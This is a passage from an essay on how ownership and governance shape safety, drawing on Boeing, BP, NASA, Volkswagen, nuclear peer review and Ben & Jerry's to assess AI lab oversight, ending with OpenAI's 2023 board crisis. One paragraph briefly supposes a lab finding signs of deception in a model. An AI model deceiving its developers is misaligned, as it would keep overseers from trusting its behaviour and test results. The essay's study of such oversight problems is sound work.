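A panel of outside experts, whose study Congress had ordered in 2020, reviewed documents and interviewed and surveyed employees at six Boeing locations, according to Aviation News. It reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the Alaska Airlines accident. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers on safety culture, that employees who check aircraft for the FAA doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to training and procedures had confused people. Boeing had reorganised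 the management of those employees to protect them. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) explains that managers could still punish them through their salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

Meanwhile, the directors were receiving regular updates on Boeing's progress against retaliation. The updates may have been accurate about new policies and training courses, but the panel learned something different because it asked the people the policies were meant to protect.

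Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case because the directors had a monitoring system and were using it, and a flawed effort is not bad faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that Zurn also noted the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose law firm represented the defendants, write that the dismissal is final. The ruling clears the directors of deliberate neglect but does not establish that their oversight worked, and the missing bolts suggest that it didn't work well enough.

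### Recovery up to 2026

The regulator took the strongest measures after the accident. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit found 97 alleged rule breaches at Boeing and Spirit. Boeing halted work at each of its airliner factories in turn to review quality, and members of the board's safety committee joined an inspection at Renton. The FAA also accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

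In October 2025 the FAA let Boeing raise production to 42 a month, which suggests its inspectors had seen some improvement. Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit that December. It remains under a two-year agreement with the Department of Justice, signed in May 2025, which required another $444.5 million for the families of people killed in the two crashes. Culture is harder to verify than production rates and payments. The best test would be to repeat the expert panel's interviews and see whether employees still fear retaliation.

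### Other explanations for Boeing's failures

The MCAS design and the missing bolts were different kinds of failure, several years apart, and no single explanation fits both equally well.

| Suspected cause | MCAS, 2011–2017 | Missing bolts, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture after the 1997 merger | Possible, but hard to test after so long | Possible, but even harder to test |
| Share buybacks | Weak; the main choices came first | Indirect, through a shortage of cash in 2020 |
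| Competition with Airbus | Strong | Moderate, through pressure to raise output |
| Delegated certification | Explains why the FAA missed the danger | Little |
| Loss of experienced staff | Little evidence | Strong |
| Supplier defects | Little; one faulty sensor came from a repair shop | Strong for the rivets, but Boeing's own workers left out the bolts |

The 1997 merger is hard to rule out as a cause of Boeing's troubles because it came fourteen years before the decision to build the 737 MAX, and almost anything that went wrong afterwards could be a delayed effect. The 787 Dreamliner, which Boeing designed after the merger, fits the theory. The FAA grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and investigators found flawed safety assumptions much like those behind MCAS. But Boeing also had serious failures before the merger, which anyone who dates its troubles from 1997 has to explain. Crashes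 in 1991 and 1994 killed 157 people, and investigators eventually attributed both to a fault in the 737's rudder control.

The timing counts against buybacks as a cause of the original design, because Boeing chose the new engines in 2011 and knew about the slow test pilot in 2012, before the buybacks that Lazonick counted. Those buybacks totaled $43.1 billion, about six times the estimated saving from not designing a new aircraft, so it seems Boeing could have paid for more testing by buying back only slightly fewer shares. The buybacks are better evidence of managers' priorities than of a shortage of money.

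They may have done more harm later. When the groundings and then the pandemic stopped most deliveries, Boeing had little cash in reserve. It borrowed $25 billion in the spring of 2020 and laid off many workers, then had to rehire in what managers called the toughest recruiting environment in decades. If Boeing had saved more cash, it might have kept more of its experienced mechanics. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the studies that link debt to injuries.

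Delegated certification helps to explain why nobody outside Boeing corrected the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on important information, and others in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Delegation removed a barrier, but it cannot explain why Boeing wanted to play down MCAS, because the commercial pressure came from elsewhere.

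The supplier problem is also partly financial. Spirit built about 70 per cent of each 737 MAX. Its main factory, in Wichita, Kansas, belonged to Boeing until 2005, when Boeing sold it to a private equity firm. Shareholders welcomed the sale, but Boeing has since reversed it by buying Spirit.

Airbus is also publicly traded, competed with Boeing in the same market, and put new engines on an old design, yet its A320neo has had no crashes comparable to those of the 737 MAX. So a stock market listing and fierce competition are not enough to cause such crashes. But the French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of Airbus, which may make its managers worry less about the share price. Airbus also had an easier engineering job, because the A320 stands higher off the ground and has more room for large engines under its wings. And it has had its own failures of conduct, including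 a €3.6 billion bribery settlement in 2020. A comparison with one company that had these advantages cannot show how much of Boeing's trouble came from its shareholders.

### BP's refinery at Texas City

BP offers clearer evidence that orders from the top affected spending on safety. On 23 March 2005, workers at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that processed petrol ingredients. Flammable liquid spouted from a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded near trailers full of contractors, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

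The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, published its findings on the accident at BP's Texas City refinery in 2007. BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. In 1999 BP's executives ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs at its refineries, and they asked for another 25 per cent in the budget for 2005, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in poor repair. Some operators working on the day of the accident had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The agency concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had damaged safety, and that BP's board had not effectively overseen efforts to prevent major accidents. It recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in refinery safety.

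Some of the danger predated BP's cuts. Amoco passed up a chance to replace the vent stack with a flare in the early 1990s, and BP did the same in 2002. This weakens the claim that the merger ruined a good refinery, but it doesn't clear investors of blame, because Amoco also had shareholders.

A separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses at every one. It could not establish that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, though it thought the company had not always provided enough. The panel's best-known finding was that BP had mistaken a low rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe. In 2004 Texas City recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, even though three workers died there that year.

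BP was a real case of the imaginary factory with better handrails and neglected valves. Its managers cared about safety in the sense that they measured it, reported it and improved the figure, but that figure was the wrong one for preventing explosions. The company promised extensive reforms after the two inquiries. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people.

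### Which lessons apply to AI companies

A lab that judges its safety by everyday error rates makes nearly the same mistake BP made with injury rates. Directors who want to know about rare dangers have to ask for different evidence, such as the results of tests that staff expected the model to fail.

What happened with MCAS at Boeing could also happen at an AI lab. Boeing employees described MCAS, a new function, as a small addition because calling it new would have led to more scrutiny. A lab that promises thorough testing for each new model has the same reason to call a much stronger system an update. Directors could guard against this by basing the testing requirements on a system's capabilities rather than its label.

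Boeing's later board suggests that expertise and a safety committee are not enough if directors get all their information from managers. AI directors could commission their own confidential interviews with staff, as Congress did at Boeing, which would be cheap at a company with a few thousand employees. Directors should also find out who sets the pay of the people who test the models, since the expert panel found that salary was one way Boeing's checkers could still be punished.

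Other lessons transfer less well, mostly because aviation had protections that AI lacks. Engineers already knew that sensors fail, and they could judge the test pilot's ten-second response against a federal guideline of four seconds. A lab that finds signs of deception in a model has no accepted threshold for judging them. Airliners had also become so safe that two crashes within five months were an unmistakable sign of a problem. AI companies have no long safety record, so a decline would be harder to notice, and they have less of a reputation to lose.

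The FAA could also stop Boeing from flying and selling aircraft. A lab can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but only if it chooses to, and it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Boeing's checkers sometimes kept quiet even though they had a formal duty to the regulator, and most of the people who test models inside AI companies answer only to their employer.

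Delaware's duty to monitor applies to AI companies incorporated there, and after *Marchand* it would be reckless for a lab's board to have no system for hearing about dangerous models. But the 2026 ruling suggests that a working committee and regular reports will usually protect directors, even if the outcome is bad. Zurn also distinguished legal compliance, which directors must monitor, from ordinary business risk, where judges are very reluctant to interfere. Boeing's directors had aviation regulations to enforce, but if no law forbids the release of a dangerous model, a court may treat the release as a business risk. A statute that makes labs follow their own published safety rules, like the one California passed in 2025, would give directors a legal obligation to monitor and give stockholders a stronger case if directors ignored it.

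## Safety under other owners: public agencies, foundations and mission guardians

Boeing and BP both answered to shareholders, so their disasters don't show whether safety culture can also decline without shareholders, or whether having none makes a company safer. Organisations with other kinds of owner offer a rough test. They include a space agency, nonprofit care homes, foundation-owned companies, and an ice cream maker whose parent company agreed to let independent directors overrule the parent.

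### NASA and the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA's rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle like this, but no mission had complied with them.

NASA has no shareholders, but Congress and the White House control its budget. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the shuttle programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. The shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the International Space Station come out of the human spaceflight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. That year NASA's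 head, Daniel Goldin, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap".

By 2001 the space station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince politicians that it could keep to a plan. It set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for an important section of the station. The date was realistic at first, but after several delays NASA could meet it only by launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, like the countdown clock in Boeing's conference room. Senior managers told the investigators that there was no undue pressure. Employees disagreed, and the investigators concluded that the evidence supported the employees.

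In October 2002, while managers were struggling to meet this schedule, another shuttle lost foam from the same part of its tank. NASA had always classed such losses as anomalies, but this time managers chose a less serious category. They gave the tank's engineers until after the next launch to explain the problem, then extended the deadline until after Columbia's. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the schedule influenced the decision.

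NASA's safety staff were in a weak position to object. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's space centres, so the people checking the programme depended on it for their funding. One official held overlapping safety jobs for the programme, a space centre and headquarters, so he was supposed to check his own work.

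Contractors employed about 90% of the shuttle's workers, and the largest contractor belonged to Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which have shareholders. But the budget cuts and the deadline came from the government. A funder who can cancel a project can apparently create the same pressure that people usually blame on investors.

### Volkswagen's powerful workers, families and state

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal American limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

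Volkswagen was listed on the stock market, but ordinary investors had little say. The Porsche and Piëch families, descendants of the original Beetle's designer, controlled just over half the votes. The German state of Lower Saxony had a fifth and Qatar 17 per cent, which left about a tenth for everyone else. Workers' representatives filled half of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers, and they could block plans to build or move a factory.

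Managers still felt strong commercial pressure. They planned to make Volkswagen the world's largest carmaker by 2018, partly by selling diesel cars to Americans. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, the company admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met new American emissions limits and attracted enough customers. Some engineers objected to the cheating software, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

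Because this was deliberate fraud, it is weaker evidence than the loss of Columbia about how people come to overlook a danger, but it is good evidence about who protects outsiders. The families wanted a bigger company, the workers and the state wanted jobs, and growth served all of them. No director represented the people who would breathe the exhaust. Adding employees or government officials to an AI lab's board might protect employees and the local economy without making the lab more careful about anyone else.

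### Nonprofit care homes

Nursing homes are better suited to statistical comparison, because thousands of them do much the same work under the same rules for different kinds of owner. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) combined the results of 82 studies. Every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference.

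Nonprofit homes had about 11 per cent more staff, or better-qualified staff. Their residents' odds of having pressure sores, which nurses can often prevent by moving patients regularly, were 9 per cent lower. The homes also seemed to restrain residents less and have fewer violations, but chance could explain those differences.

Residents choose their homes, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski and colleagues, 2013) accounts for this by using the distance from each patient's address to homes of each type. People tend to use a nearby home, and few chose their address with a nursing home in mind. Patients in nonprofit homes were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days and regained more mobility. Ownership therefore probably affects care. This is consistent with the higher death rates that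 Gupta and colleagues found after private equity firms bought nursing homes.

The coronavirus pandemic also provided some evidence about how ownership matters in a rare disaster. Stall and colleagues (2020), in *For-Profit Long-Term Care Homes and the Risk of COVID-19 Outbreaks and Resident Deaths*, studied 623 homes in Ontario, Canada. For-profit homes were no more likely to have an outbreak, but their outbreaks were larger and killed more residents. Most of the difference was associated with chain ownership and older building designs, in which more residents shared a room. In a normal year, an owner could put off rebuilding without anyone noticing much harm.

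This is the best evidence that removing the profit motive improves safety, though the improvement in the pooled studies is modest. It is hard to apply to AI because a nonprofit can pay for a care home with fees and a mortgage, while one building frontier AI needs so much money that it will probably have to turn to investors, who will want something in return.

### Companies that belong to foundations

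Nonprofit foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These industrial foundations cannot easily sell out to a bidder and have no owners of their own demanding dividends. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than companies with other owners.

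The study measured survival and debt, not accidents. Low debt might reduce accidents, since Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies that had borrowed heavily, but a company's long survival does not show that it is safe. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already sound.

Fried and Reiter argue that these foundations are a poor guide to AI labs because their missions rarely require them to give up profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research and other good causes, and it can fund those causes only if the company makes money. The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate maker, must likewise keep funding a school. By contrast, a foundation meant to prevent dangerous AI may have to block a very profitable product.

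Foundations can also be impatient. After Novo Nordisk lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the company's chair and its other independent directors in late 2025 because it wanted faster change.

The German engineering group Bosch is an even less reassuring example. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of it and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes, so it faces no pressure from outside investors. But Bosch supplied the engine-control software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2019 prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. Bosch's customers wanted the software, and customers can pressure a company whoever owns it.

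### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

Most American nuclear plant operators kept their shareholders but agreed to let their peers inspect them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check that its members met them.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO's plant reviews. Every year or two, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and presents the results to the chief executive in person. The industry's chief executives see one another's grades at an annual private meeting. An executive can tell shareholders that a regulator is being unreasonable, but it is harder to dismiss a poor grade in front of other executives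 who run the same kind of plant.

INPO can also take its criticism directly to a company's board. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but managers had not responded adequately. Its president, Zack Pate, then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive and president both left soon afterwards. AI lab directors rarely get such an assessment from outside experts who have seen the work first-hand.

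Members accept these inspections for several reasons. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any American reactor exceed that plant's own insurance, which partly solves Shavell's problem of firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Rees thought the system also depended on the federal regulator, which could deal with a member that ignored INPO.

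Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible, because the regulator also tightened its rules. But INPO's supervision may help explain why reactors did not become less safe when utilities sold them to companies that depended on market prices. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

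Public ownership did not prevent safety problems at American nuclear reactors. By the end of 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility owned by the federal government, had shut down all five of its working reactors because of such problems. Around the same time, thousands of employee concerns came to light, many from people who had been afraid to raise them.

AI labs would find INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies, so their engineers could help other companies' plants without losing customers to them. AI labs compete directly and guard their methods closely. They also don't have to pay for each other's accidents. But they share one of the nuclear industry's reasons for cooperating, because a catastrophe at any lab would probably lead governments to restrict all of them.

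### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

The nearest precedent for the mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic is an unusual board at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission with this board.

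According to Fried and Reiter, nine of the 11 seats on the Ben & Jerry's board were for independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the Ben & Jerry's name, including licences, that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They also directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled everything else, including finance and operations.

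For two decades both sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever gave way. The directors also considered suing Unilever at times.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, and the company said it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law prevented him from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling in Israel. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the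 directors publicly disowned that sentence.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their investments in Unilever. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had been buying its shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and later joined its board. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but the company had also published disappointing results, so nobody can tell how much of the loss the boycott caused.

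In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, so he could sell the ice cream throughout Israel and the West Bank without ever having to renew a licence. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued and reached a settlement, then sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and withheld promised payments. Unilever denied censoring the company. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.

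In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate listed company, Magnum. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years and counted years already served, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. The former directors allege that Magnum changed the rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

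In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit that Ben & Jerry's independent directors had brought against Unilever. The judge ruled that the merger agreement did not let them sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Mission guardians are much weaker if they cannot defend their powers in court.

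Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, free speech, economic equity, and environmental and social justice, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly and that the changes would undermine the independence of its social mission. A spokesperson replied that the appointments complied with the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The new directors' careers look well suited to the mission, so the dispute is about who should choose them.

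### Can guardians defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may do too much, and not just too little, because they lack accountability. Nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward guardians for achieving it, and if they choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for failing. They can therefore pursue their own interpretation of the mission at the company's expense. When they go too far, investors and employees respond with whatever power they have, and the mission may be worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

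Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and think it has happened twice. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, partly over safety, and most of them soon lost their seats.

Their preferred remedy is a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic has used one, though its rules have become more complicated since its founders gained so many votes. If investors strongly oppose a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off," Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism and government intervention. (Fried disclosed having been an expert witness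 in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

This risk is real, but the evidence for the argument is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. In two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not remove the guardians. Both had a crisis, but even if only half of all such arrangements ever failed, there would be a one-in-four chance of both failing. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted two decades before its public crisis, longer than any frontier lab has existed.

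The Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a licence, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money, and could give away the rights the directors wanted to withhold. It is therefore also unclear whether the directors failed because they had too much power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view of such companies, warning that the danger comes from a parent company that nobody can restrain. On that view, the directors lost because they could challenge Unilever but had too little power to prevail.

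Their mandate was also vague. Fried and Reiter contend that the dispute over Israel fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered issues such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in cows. They add that the company's charter called the mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, a clearer mandate and a quick ruling from an arbitrator might have prevented the crisis without giving investors the power to dismiss anyone. A guardian with authority over safety tests, for example, would have less room to take up unrelated causes.

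A more serious problem with the kill switch is that investors can have a financial reason to remove the guardians for doing exactly what society needs. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion and shareholders $1 trillion, as in the earlier model of safety spending, and that the guardians want to delay a model. The delay would cost the company $20 billion but make a catastrophe half a percentage point less likely, which is worth $50 billion to society but only $5 billion to shareholders. Shareholders would therefore be $15 billion better off if they dismissed the guardians.

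Investors might make this mistake because they sincerely believe the guardians have exaggerated the danger, as many bank shareholders presumably would have in 2006. Fried and Reiter's reassurance works only if investors recognise a serious danger in time, but society needs guardians most when investors don't. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. It could have that effect even if nobody ever used it, and outsiders would struggle to tell a guardian who had quietly backed off from one who had seen no reason to act.

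A kill switch is still better than nothing if the guardians are foolish or corrupt, but a court or public official could hold it instead. They could remove guardians for specified kinds of misconduct, and would not lose money whenever the guardians did their job. Fried and Reiter note that the attorneys general of Delaware and California already oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, but doubt that they have the will or resources to do so effectively.

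Fried and Reiter's strongest point is that if guardians at one lab abandon a dangerous but profitable project, a lab without guardians can take it up. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own AI companies, did not adopt any kind of guardian.

### What the safer organisations have in common

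The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that had better records and, like NASA, no shareholders. Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had never had a reactor accident. SUBSAFE is the Navy's programme for preventing the loss of submarines. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, checks rockets for the Air Force before they launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, though the rockets and their cargoes also differed.

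Since NASA had the same kind of owner, ownership cannot explain its worse record. These three organisations and INPO share several features that NASA lacked, and some of them also appear in foundation-owned companies:

- **Safety staff control the safety rules.** At Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, a manager who is responsible for costs and deadlines cannot waive a technical requirement. Someone with separate authority has to agree. The investigators considered this separation crucial.
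- **The people being checked do not control the checkers' budget.** SUBSAFE is relatively immune to budget pressure, and INPO gets its money from the whole industry. NASA's shuttle managers decided how much safety work to buy.
- **Bad news has more than one route to the top.** INPO can take a complaint to a company's directors if the chief executive ignores it. At Naval Reactors, if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers are expected to examine it more critically themselves.
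- **Leaders stay long enough to live with the results.** The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. Danish foundations also keep managers for longer than other owners do, although nobody has shown that this prevents accidents.
- **The overseers understand the technology and have a specific job.** INPO's inspectors run reactors themselves. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a mission broad enough for people to disagree in good faith about what it included.

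The investigators chose these organisations because they already had good records, and a careless organisation could adopt the same rules without becoming any safer. The first two features have the strongest support, because without them, nobody at NASA had both the independence and the authority to insist on solving the foam problem before the next launch.

None of these features requires a particular kind of owner. A publicly traded lab could give its head of safety an independent budget and the power to block a release. But its managers could take that power back when it became expensive, unless doing so required the consent of someone they could not dismiss.

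## OpenAI: nonprofit control, investors and the safety record

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015, and the company's managers have never been able to dismiss their overseers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but reinstated him within five days. Since then, investors have gained a larger claim on OpenAI's profits, and the company's safety committee has gained firmer legal powers.

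### From charity to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a research charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, far too little to build frontier models.

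In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit. The company could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff, but the first investors could earn no more than 100 times their money, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By 2024 it had invested $13 billion and had the right to 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it earned that money back, according to TIME. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman argued in court in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money.

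The cap probably did little to reduce capital pressure. An investor who put in $1 billion would reach the cap only after collecting $100 billion, and until then would want profits as much as any other shareholder. Legal control was the more important protection. Investors could not vote the directors out, the directors had no duty to make money for investors, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

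### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Any four members could replace the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

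- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft had only minutes' notice.
- **The weekend.** Microsoft and several venture capital funds pressed for Altman's return. Some investors considered suing, but they had little to sue over. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. When she sided with Altman's supporters, it replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.
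- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft had by now offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** That night the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

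Nobody had the legal power to reverse the dismissal, and the directors could have stayed in office until the last employee left. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its job offer let staff leave without giving up their work. According to California Insider, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had made the offer to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have wiped out Microsoft's investment. The venture capital funds had less leverage, though the threat to the employee share sale gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back.

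These threats could work even on directors who cared nothing about money. Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research at an ordinary listed company, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Directors who wanted AI developed cautiously could reasonably prefer to give in, which is why Fried and Reiter count OpenAI among the guardians who damaged their own mission.

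### Lost trust or a dispute about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The review also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to dismiss him.

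The directors who dismissed Altman had complained of a "consistent pattern of lying" and problems with safety procedures. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions.

More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman came to trial. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Altman was asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say so.

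Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, said OpenAI and Microsoft bypassed a safety process when Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but said OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for later ones. This is one of the few documented cases in which an investor's own conduct weakened a safety check at OpenAI, though Microsoft was acting as a business partner that wanted to use the product, and nobody has shown that it demanded less testing.

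This testimony needs some discounting because Musk owns a rival lab and his lawyers were building a case. Piedmont Exedra reports that three witnesses suggested in one day that OpenAI was failing its mission: Campbell, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofits. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, however, Campbell said that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors had to decide Musk's claims about the charity, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman in 2023.

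The two explanations are compatible, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model alarms them. The review is evidence against the popular theory that the board was trying to stop a dangerous invention, but it does not show that the dispute was unrelated to safety. On either account, investors had little to do with the dismissal, though they played a large part in reversing it.

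### The Superalignment pledge and the departures of 2024

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

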